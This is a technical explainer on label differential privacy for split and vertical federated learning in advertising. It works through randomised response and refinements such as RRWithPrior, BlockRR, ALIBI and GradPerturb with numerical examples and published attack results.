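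Dividing a privacy budget among one person's labels makes each label noisier. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using labels that record which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. To protect all m of a person's labels at a total of ε, randomised response must run at ε/m for each. At a total of 1, someone with a single label reports it truthfully 73% of the time. With ten labels, each is truthful only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. For large m, their bound on the model's error grows with the square root of m, although more data per person would normally reduce the error.

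Zhang and colleagues propose a different algorithm whose error falls as m rises. It averages the gradients from each person's labels and adds noise to the aggregate. The shop cannot use this method directly, because the platform needs a separate gradient for every click.

### Labels that move together

Ann and her three flatmates share a subscription, so either all four count as buyers or none does. The shop randomises their labels independently at ε = 0.5. The formal guarantee still holds, because it compares datasets that differ in a single label, whether or not such datasets could arise in practice. But the platform receives four randomised labels that all reflect the same fact. Together they can multiply the platform's odds that the flatmates are buyers by up to e^2, or 7.4, while one label could multiply them by 1.6 at most. If the platform started from a 10% chance that Ann bought,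 four labels could raise it to 45%, compared with 15% for one.

*Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* (2025) describes a similar guarantee as holding even if the attacker knows everything about everyone except the one protected value. That is true, but it doesn't help Ann, because an attacker who knows her flatmates' labels already knows hers without the messages.

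The definition therefore still holds when data are correlated, but people can conclude less from it. If the shop knows which customers form a household, it can treat them as one person and split the privacy budget between them, but it cannot do this for every pattern in the data. Labels also depend on features, and Wu and colleagues stress that differential privacy does not aim to prevent statistical inference from that dependence.

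### Training again on the same labels

Advertisers retrain their models often. If the shop draws fresh noise each time, the privacy budgets add up. A year of weekly runs at ε = 0.1 gives a total of ε = 5.2, which allows a likelihood ratio of up to 181. This total is valid even if the platform changes its behaviour in response to earlier runs. As Chua and colleagues note, composition holds when each procedure can use the output of the previous one.

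The shop can avoid the extra privacy loss by randomising each label once, storing the result and using it in every run. But if someone makes a purchase after the first run, their label changes and the shop must randomise the new one, which doubles their total privacy loss.

The privacy guarantee must also cover discarded training runs. Developers typically train a model many times to choose settings such as the learning rate, and in split learning the platform sees the gradients from every attempt. Even if the shop trains on stored noisy labels, its choice of settings can leak information about the true labels if it uses them to test those settings. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous system should tune its settings privately and that they skipped this step for simplicity.

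### Platforms that collude

With several feature parties, the effect of collusion depends on what the shop's guarantee covers. If it covers everything the shop sends to anyone, collusion does not weaken it, because it already applies to the pooled messages. If the shop instead trains with three platforms, draws independent noise for each and guarantees ε = 1 only for the messages sent to each one, the bound for all three platforms' pooled messages is ε = 3, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 20.

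*Inherit Differential Privacy in Distributed Setting* rules this out by defining multiparty differential privacy so that the guarantee must hold for the combined view of each subgroup of parties. The shop can meet that requirement without extra noise if it uses the same randomised label to compute the gradients for all three platforms.

### Crafted embeddings

Li et al. and Yang et al. both assume that the platform follows the protocol. The shop doesn't need this assumption if it randomises its labels before training. Its replies then depend on the true labels only through the randomised ones, whatever embeddings the platform sends, so post-processing preserves the guarantee. The platform may damage the model or extract more of the information that ε allows, but it cannot exceed that limit.

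Noise on the gradients gives the intended protection only if it is large enough for the gap between the gradients that the shop might send. For Ann, the two possible gradients differ by ∇h(z), which the platform influences through the embedding z. Suppose the shop adds Laplace noise, a common choice for differential privacy, along the line between the two gradients and sizes it for a gap of 1. If the platform finds an embedding for which the gap is 5, the ε of that message is five times what the shop intended. The shop can prevent this by shortening gradients above a set length, or by scaling the noise to the actual gap. Yang and colleagues scale the noise, and their privacy proof for a single message holds for any pair of gradients.

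A malicious platform can also put Ann into hundreds of batches to collect more replies about her. If the shop computes every reply from one stored noisy label, the extra replies add nothing to her ε. If it draws fresh noise for each reply, it has to count the requests and stop answering once her privacy budget runs out.

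## Randomised response on labels and its refinements

The shop can satisfy label DP by randomly changing some of its labels before training starts. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) traces the method to Stanley Warner, who proposed in 1965 that people answering a sensitive survey question should give an untruthful answer with a known probability. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have evaded tax, and each person privately spins a wheel that tells them to answer truthfully 75% of the time and falsely 25% of the time. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person evaded tax, but the researchers can still estimate how common tax evasion is. If a share s of people evaded tax, the share who say yes is 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s). When 35% say yes, s is 20%.

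### The rule for K classes

Randomised response on labels works the same way, except that the shop spins the wheel on its customers' behalf. With K possible labels, it reports the true label with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and each of the other K − 1 labels with probability 1 / (e^ε + K − 1).

This mechanism satisfies label DP. If two datasets differ only in Ann's label, the probability of any given report about her is, under either dataset, one of the two probabilities above, and the larger is e^ε times the smaller. Everyone else's labels are the same in both datasets and the shop randomises them independently, so they multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Any complete list of noisy labels is therefore at most e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. Summing over the lists in any set S preserves the inequality, so label DP holds with δ = 0. By post-processing,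 every gradient that the shop computes from the noisy labels has the same guarantee.

The probability of reporting the true label falls quickly as the number of classes grows:

| ε | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 15.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 96.8% |

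Some papers state the rule differently. *Label differential privacy via clustering* (Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2021) replaces a label with probability K/(e^ε + K − 1), but draws the replacement from all K labels, including the true one. With two classes and ε = 1, 54% of labels are replaced. Half of the replacements match the original, so 73% of labels are still true, as in the table.

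### Rare labels

When few people buy, most of those labelled as buyers in the noisy data bought nothing. If 3% of 10,000 clicks led to a purchase and ε = 2, the shop reports 88.1% of labels truthfully, so 264 of the 300 buyers are still labelled as buyers. The shop also labels 1,156 of the 9,700 non-buyers as buyers. About 19% of the 1,420 reported buyers therefore bought something. At the 0.6% purchase rate in Alibaba's data, the share would be 4%.

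With two classes, a report that someone bought raises the odds that they did by a factor of e^ε. For half of the reported buyers to be real, ε must be 3.5 when 3% of people buy, and 5.1 at Alibaba's rate. The false buyers protect Ann, because a platform that sees her reported as a buyer has good reason to doubt it, but they also make the data much harder to learn from.

### One flip for the whole of training

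Ghazi and colleagues randomise each label once and reuse the result in every pass over the data, so the total privacy loss stays at ε, as it does when the shop retrains on stored noisy labels.

If the shop instead randomises Ann's label afresh in each of 21 passes, at ε = 1 each time, the total ε is 21. The platform can read one noisy label from each gradient and take the majority, which is right 98.9% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a single noisy label.

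### Sending the noisy labels directly

The attacks on gradients still work when the shop trains on noisy labels, but they recover only the noisy labels. These are already private, so the shop could send them all to the platform instead of exchanging gradients. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2022) call this arrangement feature-oblivious label DP in *Regression with Label Differential Privacy*. The label party sends one randomised message without using any features, and the feature party trains the model alone. They consider this the simplest option for an advertiser.

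Split learning is still useful if the shop has its own features or does not want the platform to hold the whole model. It also lets the shop use the model's predictions to choose the noise or interpret the noisy labels, as some of the methods below do.

### Correcting the bias

Flipping labels shifts the gradients systematically as well as making them noisier. Let q be the probability of a flip, 1/(e^ε + 1), and let ỹ be the noisy label. Its average for a person with true label y is

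(1 − q)y + q(1 − y) = q + (1 − 2q)y.

The gradient contains p − ỹ, so training pushes the prediction p towards q + (1 − 2q)r, where r is the person's real chance of buying. At ε = 2, someone with a 3% chance of buying gets a prediction of 14%. The predictions are still in the right order, because the formula rises with r, but an advertiser who bases bids on these probabilities would pay far too much.

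To remove the bias, the shop can solve the equation for y and train on the corrected label

(ỹ − q) / (1 − 2q),

which equals y on average. Its variance is q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)², or e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

| ε | Flip probability q | Corrected label if reported a buyer | Corrected label if reported a non-buyer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.16 | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.58 | −0.58 | 0.92 |
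| 0.1 | 47.5% | 10.51 | −9.51 | 99.9 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 10, while the true labels are 0 or 1. To estimate a group's purchase rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the shop would need about 920,000 records at ε = 1 and 100 million at ε = 0.1. The larger figure is roughly nine times the number of records Alibaba released.

For K classes, Ghazi and colleagues correct the gradient itself. Let g_k be the gradient the shop would send if the label were k. The corrected gradient is

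ĝ = (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1) · (g_ỹ − Σ_k g_k/(e^ε + K − 1)).

With two classes, this gives the same result as the corrected label. The shop can compute every g_k from the embedding and its own top part, so it needs nothing more from the platform. The correction causes no further privacy loss because it uses only the noisy label.

Ghazi and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses such as that of logistic regression, the error above that of the best possible model is at most proportional to K/(ε√n), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of examples. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as much data to keep the same bound. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters in the model, whereas full differential privacy unavoidably adds error that grows with that number. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In their experiments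 with neural networks, they left the bias uncorrected and relied on mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels and tolerates random label errors well.

The shop can also correct the predictions after training by subtracting q from each one and dividing by 1 − 2q. This works to the extent that the model has learned the noisy probabilities accurately.

### Ruling out unlikely labels

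Plain randomised response wastes much of its probability on unlikely labels. Suppose the shop sells five subscription plans, and past sales suggest that a customer like Ann chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10%, 6% and 4%. At ε = 1, plain randomised response reports her plan correctly 40.5% of the time, and often reports one of the three least likely plans instead.

Ghazi and colleagues' RRWithPrior restricts the reports to the k likeliest labels:

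1. For each k from 1 to K, the shop adds up the prior probabilities of the k likeliest labels and multiplies the sum by e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). The result is the chance of a correct report if only those k labels are allowed.
2. It picks the k with the highest chance.
3. If the true label is among the k likeliest, the shop applies ordinary randomised response to those k labels. If not, it reports one of them at random, each with probability 1/k.

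For Ann's five plans, the calculation is:

| k | Prior probability covered | Chance of a truthful report if covered | Chance of a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 73.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 57.6% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 96% | 47.5% | 45.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

The shop picks k = 2. If Ann has one of the two popular plans, the shop reports that plan with probability 73.1% and the other popular plan with probability 26.9%. If she has an unpopular plan, it reports one of the two popular plans, each with probability 50%. The probability of either report is therefore 73.1%, 50% or 26.9%, depending on Ann's true plan, so either report is at most e times as likely under one true plan as under another.

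No other ε-private method gives a higher chance of a correct report when the prior is accurate. To prove this, Ghazi and colleagues treat the reporting probabilities as the unknowns of a linear program. Let r_y be the chance of reporting label y truthfully. Differential privacy requires that someone whose label is not y still gets the report y with probability at least e^(−ε) r_y. One person's reporting probabilities add up to 1, so for every label y,

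r_y + e^(−ε) Σ_{c≠y} r_c ≤ 1.

A linear program has an optimum at a corner of the region its constraints allow. At every corner here except the one where every r_y is zero, r_y equals e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) for some set of k labels and zero for all others. For each k, the best set contains the k most likely labels, which is the set RRWithPrior uses.

The theorem maximises the share of correct labels, which is the wrong goal when positives are rare. With 3% buyers and ε = 2, reporting "no purchase" for everyone is right 97% of the time, compared with 88.1% for ordinary randomised response. RRWithPrior therefore reports "no purchase" for everyone, leaving the model nothing to learn from. A separate prior for each customer helps only if some customers have a predicted chance of buying between 12% and 88%, and few do in advertising.

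The prior can be wrong in other ways too. If the shop fixes k and corrects the bias, Ghazi and colleagues' error bound has a term proportional to k/(ε√n) and another proportional to the share of people whose true label is outside their top k. More data shrinks only the first term.

If the prior comes from public knowledge or old sales figures, the shop can run RRWithPrior alone. It must not use a prior that depends on the label it is about to randomise, such as the prediction of a model trained on Ann's true plan.

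### Learning the prior during training

If the shop has no ready-made prior, it can learn one from its own noisy labels. Ghazi and colleagues call this method label privacy multi-stage training (LP-MST). The shop splits the customers into groups without looking at their labels. It applies plain randomised response to the first group and trains a model on the result. For each customer in the second group, the model predicts the probability of each label, and the shop uses these probabilities as the prior for RRWithPrior. It then trains on both groups and repeats the process for any remaining groups.

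In one run on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2, the first stage used 65% of the images. For the other 35%, RRWithPrior chose among an average of 1.86 labels instead of ten. The true label was among the model's two best guesses for about 90% of the test images. If k were 2 for every second-stage image, about 79% of the second-stage labels would therefore be correct, compared with 45% in the first stage.

Two stages at ε = 2 have a total privacy loss of 2, not 4, because the shop randomises each true label only once. Suppose Ann is in the second group. The probability of everything the procedure produces, including all the noisy labels and intermediate models, is a product of factors. Only one factor depends on her true label: the probability of her noisy label given the first-stage model. Changing her true label multiplies that factor by at most e^ε. Every later step uses only her noisy label. This is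 parallel composition, in which privacy losses do not add up across procedures that each use different people's data.

The guarantee covers the transcript as well as the final model, so it holds even if the shop publishes every noisy label and intermediate model. In split learning, the shop computes the priors by running the platform's embeddings through the top part of the model, so the platform doesn't have to share raw features. False embeddings could distort the priors but not weaken the guarantee, because RRWithPrior satisfies it for any prior that doesn't depend on the label being randomised.

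### Keeping the rare classes

If RRWithPrior uses one prior for everyone, the rarest classes may disappear from the noisy data, which Liu and Ding call class collapse. In their tests on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, models trained this way never recognised any of the four rare classes. These tests are somewhat unfair to LP-MST, which computes a separate prior for each image and can keep a rare class where the image suggests it.

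Liu and Ding's alternative, BlockRR, favours common labels but can still report rare ones. It counts a class as common if its share is at least e^(−1/σ) times that of the largest class, where σ is a setting. For the five plans and σ = 1, the cut-off is 37% of 50%, or 18%, so the two most popular plans count as common. A second setting, l, determines how strongly the method favours the common classes. For a customer with a rare plan, the shop reports each of the l most popular plans with probability 1/K.

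With l = 2 and ε = 1, if the customer has a popular plan, the shop reports that plan 45.2% of the time, the other popular plan 16.6% and each unpopular plan 12.7%. If the customer has an unpopular plan, the shop reports that plan 34.6% of the time, each popular plan 20% and each other unpopular plan 12.7%. No report is more than e times as likely under one true plan as under another.

| Method (ε = 1) | True report, popular plans | True report, unpopular plans | Correct reports overall |
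|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| RRWithPrior | 73.1% | 0% | 58.5% |
| BlockRR | 45.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% |

BlockRR is thus a compromise, and in this example it is much closer to plain randomised response. It becomes plain randomised response when l = 0, and other settings reproduce RRWithPrior and the two methods for numerical labels described below.

The shop can run BlockRR alone because it needs only the overall share of each class. Liu and Ding estimate the shares from a random 1% of the records, add noise to the counts and train on the other 99%. The total privacy loss remains ε by parallel composition. The resulting prior is rough. A class with 1,000 images has about ten in the 1% sample, and at ε = 0.6 the noise in its count has a standard deviation of nearly five.

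### Borrowing labels from similar people

Esfandiari and colleagues use features to choose more plausible replacement labels. They cluster people with similar features, without using the labels. In each cluster, the shop calculates each label's share, adds Laplace noise, raises any share below a minimum τ to τ, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Then, with probability λ, it replaces each person's label with one drawn from their cluster's adjusted shares.

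The minimum is essential for privacy. If nobody else in Ann's cluster had her plan and the shares could be zero, a report of that plan would prove that it was hers. The total privacy loss is

ε = 1/σ + ln(1 + (1 − λ)/(λτ)),

where σ here sets the size of the Laplace noise.

With ten classes, τ = 2%, λ = 95% and σ = 10, ε is 1.39. In a cluster where almost everyone has the same label, that label's share is 82% after the adjustment. The shop then reports it truthfully 83% of the time, compared with 31% for plain randomised response at the same ε. But if someone in the cluster has a different label, the shop reports it truthfully only 7% of the time. The noisy labels mostly describe the cluster, so a model trained on them learns little about how people within it differ.

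The shop can correct for this by changing the loss function. Natarajan and colleagues developed such a correction for two classes in 2013, and Esfandiari and colleagues extended it to more classes by inverting the matrix of reporting probabilities. The correction removes the bias but amplifies the noise. The error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 in the example, so a full correction would need 400 times as many records for the same bound. Without the correction, a gap remains however much data the shop has, unless everyone in a cluster has the same chance of each label.

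In vertical federated learning, neither party can form these clusters and randomise the labels alone, unless the shop has useful features of its own. The platform can cluster the users and send the shop each user's cluster number. The shop then learns something about each user's features, but less than it would from a detailed embedding. The label guarantee is unaffected because the clusters do not depend on the labels. The noisy labels and the adjusted loss are also private, so the shop can use both to compute the gradients it returns.

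Esfandiari and colleagues also describe a version for people who each hold their own label. Each person asks a random member of the cluster for a label and forwards the answer. This version is of little use in split learning, where the shop already holds all the labels.

Clusters can also supply priors for RRWithPrior. Ghazi and colleagues grouped the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 100 clusters, using an image model trained without labels. They used ε = 0.05 of the privacy budget for noisy counts of the labels in each cluster and the rest for RRWithPrior. The noise had a standard deviation of about 57 images, compared with an average cluster size of 500, so a dominant label would still stand out.

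### Adding noise to a vector and updating with Bayes' rule

The methods so far report a single label. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) argues that this throws away information. Its method, ALIBI, represents each label as a vector with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for the others. Changing the label changes two entries by 1 each, so adding Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to every entry gives label DP. The shop adds the noise once and stores the result.

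During training, the shop combines the stored vector with the model's current prediction. Suppose Ann's vector is (0, 1), for "no purchase" and "purchase", and the noise at ε = 1 turns it into (−0.8, 1.9). This noisy vector is e (about 2.7) times more likely to arise if she bought than if she did not. If the model gives her a 10% chance of buying, Bayes' rule raises it to 23%, which the shop uses as her training label. If a later version of the model predicts 40%, the same vector gives 64%. The shop can recompute the label repeatedly without further privacy loss because it never uses the true label again.

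The updated probabilities stay between 0 and 1, unlike the corrected labels. When the model's original prediction is right, they average out to that prediction and so leave the model unchanged on average.

For yes-no labels, however, the Laplace noise itself has no advantage over randomised response. ALIBI's vector gives a likelihood ratio between the two answers of at most e^ε, and often less, whereas randomised response always gives a ratio of exactly e^ε. The shop could turn a randomised label into a vector with the same distribution as ALIBI's by adding more noise, so the randomised label is at least as informative. It can apply Bayes' rule to randomised labels too. Malek and colleagues' argument for vectors is more relevant to problems with many classes, and they report their gains on CIFAR-100.

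The shop can add the noise by itself. It needs predictions for the Bayesian step, which it gets from the embeddings during normal training. Everything the shop returns depends on the true labels only through the stored vectors, so the transcript satisfies label DP at the original ε.

### Letting many models vote

Malek and colleagues' second method, PATE-FM, trains on true labels and adds noise afterwards. It adapts private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), in which many "teacher" models train on separate parts of the data and vote on labels for a "student" model.

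In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, they divided the 50,000 labels among 200 teachers, so each had 250. Every teacher could also use all the images without their labels. The teachers then voted on the labels of randomly chosen images. The procedure added noise to the votes, skipped images without enough agreement and passed the winning labels to a student model. After receiving 500 labels, the student trained on them and all the unlabelled images. One person's label can influence only one teacher, and therefore only one vote per image, so moderate noise is enough to hide it.

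Both teachers and student learn with FixMatch, an algorithm for data with few labels. The model predicts the label of a slightly altered image and, if its confidence is high enough, is trained to give the same label to a heavily altered version. Images are easy to alter without changing what they show, but there is no obvious way to do this with browsing records. The teacher-student method also used 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computing as ALIBI.

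PATE-FM is a poor fit for split learning because it adds noise only to the teachers' votes, after the teachers have been trained on true labels. If the shop trained the 200 teachers jointly with the platform, it would send the platform gradients computed from those labels, and the platform could infer the labels from them. The training transcript would therefore not satisfy label DP, even though the student would.

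The platform could avoid this without sharing its raw features by computing embeddings with a model trained without labels and sending them to the shop once. The shop could train its teachers on these fixed embeddings without returning gradients, then send only the winning labels, which the platform could use to train the student.

### Numerical labels

Some labels are amounts, such as how much a customer spent. If the shop treated every amount as a separate class, randomised response would often replace a small purchase with a large one.

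In their regression paper, Ghazi and colleagues propose randomised response on bins. The shop divides the range of amounts into intervals, chooses a value to represent each one and applies randomised response to these values. Suppose purchases of €10, €20, €90 and €100 are equally common, and ε = 1. Squared error is then lowest with two bins, one for the two small amounts and one for the two large ones, and reported values of about €37 and €73. These values are closer to the middle of the range than the amounts in their bins because any report may be false.

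| Method (ε = 1) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Randomised response on the four amounts | €47.7 |
| Reporting the average, €55, for everyone | €40.3 |
| Randomised response on two bins | €35.8 |

Plain randomised response is worse here than giving no information. Ghazi and colleagues prove that, if the distribution of labels is known, the best choice of bins achieves the smallest expected gap between true and noisy labels that any ε-private method can, for all the usual regression losses. They find the bins by dynamic programming, which builds the best division of the whole range from the best divisions of its lower parts. *GOPHER* (2025) considers the same mechanism for genetic studies, where the private label is a person's measured trait.

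A model can predict poorly even when the noisy labels are close to the true ones. In the example, the noisy reports for people who always spend €100 average €64, so a model trained on enough of them would predict €64. *Optimal Unbiased Randomizers for Regression with Label Differential Privacy* (2023) addresses this by requiring the noisy label to equal the true one on average. The noisy values must then spread more widely, as with corrected yes-no labels.

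*RPWithPrior* (Liu and Huang, 2026) treats amounts as continuous instead of sorting them into bins. The method chooses an interval that contains most of the labels and a distance ζ that counts as close. It then extends the interval by ζ at each end and reports a random value from it, with extra probability on values within ζ of the true amount. With an interval from €0 to €100, ζ = €10 and ε = 1, the report is within €10 of the true amount 35% of the time, compared with 17% for a uniformly random report.

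A wider interval covers more people but makes each report less accurate, so Liu and Huang choose the interval that maximises the overall chance of a close report. One version replaces any amount above €100 with a random value from the whole extended range, so the shop would lose all information about its largest sales, which may matter most to it. Another version treats such amounts as €100.

The shop can run both regression methods on its own and send the noisy amounts in a single message. Both methods require the distribution of amounts in advance, and estimating it privately uses part of the privacy budget. If the shop uses ε₁ for the estimate and ε₂ for the reports, the total is ε₁ + ε₂, because both steps use every label.

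Ghazi and colleagues estimate the distribution by counting how many purchases fall at each amount and adding noise to the counts. At ε₁ = 0.05, the noise has a scale of 40 purchases per count, which hardly matters with a million records and a few hundred amounts. Liu and Huang instead add noise to every individual amount before counting. For amounts up to €400, even at the looser ε₁ = 0.5, the noise has a scale of €800, which would badly blur the distribution. The shop already holds all the true amounts, so it should add noise to the counts and avoid that loss.

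## Adding noise to gradients, and keeping a second model on true labels

Instead of randomising its labels before training, the shop can compute each gradient from the true label and add noise before sending it. The obvious method is to add independent Gaussian noise to every number in the gradient. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested gradient noise against their own attack and found it a reasonable defence on simple datasets, but on complex ones it reduced accuracy too much for the privacy it gave. Yang and colleagues proposed GradPerturb, which adds noise in only one direction.

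### Noise along one line

GradPerturb grew out of the shortest-distance attack, in which the platform picks the candidate gradient closer to the one it received. Write g₀ for the non-buyer's gradient, g₁ for the buyer's and g̃ = g_y + R for the noisy gradient that the shop sends. The guess then depends only on the sign of

‖g̃ − g₀‖² − ‖g̃ − g₁‖² = ⟨g₁ − g₀, g_y − g_{1−y}⟩ + 2⟨g₁ − g₀, R⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The true label y determines the first term. The noise R affects only the second term, and only through its component along g₁ − g₀, so noise in any other direction cannot mislead this attacker. If the gradient has 128 entries, only 1/128 of the total variance of independent noise lies along g₁ − g₀.

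GradPerturb therefore puts all the noise on that line. The shop computes the gradient for both labels, draws a random number u and sends

g_y + u(g_{1−y} − g_y).

Yang and colleagues consider two ways to draw u:

- **Laplace.** u comes from a Laplace distribution centred on 0 with scale 1/ε.
- **Discrete.** u is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and 0 otherwise.

Ann's gradient is (−0.54, −0.72) if she bought and (0.06, 0.08) if she did not. Suppose she bought. With u = 0.5, the shop sends (−0.24, −0.32), halfway between the two. With u = −1, it sends (−1.14, −1.52), which is further from the non-buyer's gradient than the true one is. With u = 1, it sends (0.06, 0.08), the non-buyer's gradient.

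The discrete version is equivalent to randomised response, because it always sends one of the two candidate gradients and sends the wrong one as often as randomised response flips a label.

The Laplace version also randomises labels. Every message GradPerturb can send has the form g₀ + x(g₁ − g₀), where x is the label plus noise. With cross-entropy loss, this equals (p − x)∇h(z), the ordinary gradient with x in place of y. When u is 0.5, the shop in effect trains on the label 0.5.

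Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to a number that is either 0 or 1 makes any result at most e^ε times as likely under one value as under the other. The gradient is post-processing of that result, so it has the same privacy guarantee.

With K classes, the shop draws the same noisy vector that ALIBI stores and uses its entries as weights to combine the K possible gradients. The discrete version again becomes randomised response, so it suits language models poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the labels for these models are the text itself, shifted by one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, randomised response reports the true token less than 0.01% of the time at ε = 1, and only 41% of the time even at ε = 10.

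### Training with noisy updates on both sides

Yang and colleagues built a full training algorithm around GradPerturb, called Transcript Private Split Learning (TPSL). It uses each training example once:

1. The platform sends the embeddings for a batch.
2. For each user, the shop computes the loss under both possible labels. From each loss it derives a gradient for the embedding and an update for its own top part.
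3. The shop applies GradPerturb to the pair of gradients, and separately to the pair of updates.
4. It sends the noisy gradients to the platform and changes its top part using the noisy updates.
5. The platform updates the bottom part as usual.

The shop adds noise even to updates that it never sends, because they affect the gradients it sends later. If it instead trained the top part on true labels, Ann's label would slightly change the top part's parameters, and with them the vector ∇h(z) in every later user's gradient. GradPerturb would not hide this change, because it only moves a gradient along its own line. With the discrete version, Ben's gradient in the next batch would be one of two exact vectors if Ann bought, and generally one of two different vectors if she did not. Some messages would then be possible under only one of Ann's labels, so no finite ε would hold with δ = 0.

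Without the noisy updates, GradPerturb does not make the later steps private with respect to Ann's label. Composition would not restore the guarantee, because it adds up the losses of steps that are each private. Yang and colleagues give a milder reason for the noisy updates, that without them the privacy budget would grow with the number of batches.

With noisy updates, TPSL satisfies transcript DP at 2ε however many batches there are. To see why, let D and D′ differ only in Ann's label, and let b be her batch. Take any complete record of the messages and of the updates to both parts of the model. Its probability is a product of three factors:

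- **Before batch b.** The shop has not yet used Ann's label, so this factor is the same under D and D′.
- **In batch b.** Ann's label affects two random vectors, her gradient and her update. Each is at most e^ε times as likely under one label as under the other. The shop draws their noise independently, so together they can differ by a factor of e^(2ε).
- **After batch b.** Once the record up to this point is given, both parts of the model have the same parameters under D and D′. All the remaining labels are the same too, so this factor is also the same.

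The whole record is therefore at most e^(2ε) times as likely under one dataset as under the other, and summing over any set of records preserves the inequality.

The total privacy loss is 2ε because the shop draws noise for Ann twice, which amounts to using two noisy labels. By the chain rule, her gradient and her update share a factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. If the shop perturbs that derivative once and computes both vectors from it, the total falls to ε. To stay within a total of 1 with two independent flips, the shop would have to run each at ε = 0.5, and each would keep the true label 62.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a single flip at ε = 1.

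**Several passes over the data.** The proof assumes that each example appears once. For longer training, Yang and colleagues have the shop record the number u it drew for each person and reuse it in every later pass. They state without proof that the result is still private, which follows because a recorded u amounts to a stored noisy label. However, the errors never average out. If the shop drew a noisy label of 3.7 for Ann, every pass trains the model towards 3.7.

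### Results on Avazu and Criteo

Yang and colleagues tested TPSL on the two public advertising datasets, with a single draw of noise per example. The platform's part had a feature-encoding layer and two layers of 128 units each, and the shop's part had two more of the same size. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, at three strengths. Gaussian noise does not satisfy the definition with δ = 0, so those runs have no ε.

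The attack columns are AUCs. "Predicted" is the value that theory gives for the shortest-distance attack.

| Data | Noise | ε | Test AUC | Shortest distance | Predicted | Gradient length | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | Laplace | 0.1 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.493 | 0.485 |
| Avazu | Flips | 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.527 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Avazu | Gaussian | – | 0.666 | 0.525 | – | 0.512 | 0.500 |
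| Avazu | Laplace | 1 | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.578 | 0.574 |
| Avazu | Flips | 1 | 0.734 | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Avazu | Gaussian | – | 0.738 | 0.646 | – | 0.544 | 0.536 |
| Avazu | Laplace | 10 | 0.752 | 0.962 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Avazu | Flips | 10 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Avazu | Gaussian | – | 0.752 | 1.000 | – | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Criteo | Laplace | 0.1 | 0.710 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
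| Criteo | Flips | 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.526 | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| Criteo | Gaussian | – | 0.661 | 0.526 | – | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| Criteo | Laplace | 1 | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Criteo | Flips | 1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.728 |
| Criteo | Gaussian | – | 0.755 | 0.641 | – | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| Criteo | Laplace | 10 | 0.778 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| Criteo | Flips | 10 | 0.779 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
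| Criteo | Gaussian | – | 0.779 | 1.000 | – | 0.904 | 0.916 |

Laplace noise at ε = 1 reduced the Avazu model's test AUC by about 0.01, from 0.752 without protection. At ε = 0.1, the model lost a third of its advantage over random ranking with Laplace noise and almost half with label flipping.

The shortest-distance attack gives a yes-or-no guess and is wrong equally often for clickers and non-clickers, so its predicted AUC equals its chance of being right. With flips, it is right whenever the shop did not flip the label, which has probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). With Laplace noise, it is right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), because it is wrong only when the noise moves the label more than halfway towards the other value. Ten of the twelve results are within 0.003 of the predictions.

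One of the two exceptions looks like a copying error. For Laplace noise on Avazu at ε = 10, the shortest-distance figure is 0.962 and the spectral figure is 0.997, but the theory predicts 0.997 for shortest distance. Swapping the two figures would make the row fit the theory and bring the spectral and gradient-length results into close agreement, as in most other rows.

The other exception, flips on Avazu at ε = 1, is harder to explain. The attack should recover only the flipped label, which is right 73.1% of the time, but the reported AUC is 0.779. The dataset is too large for chance to explain the difference. The other two attacks in the same row have AUCs of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although they reached 0.73 on Criteo. All three figures are therefore doubtful and poor evidence that flips leak more than the theory allows.

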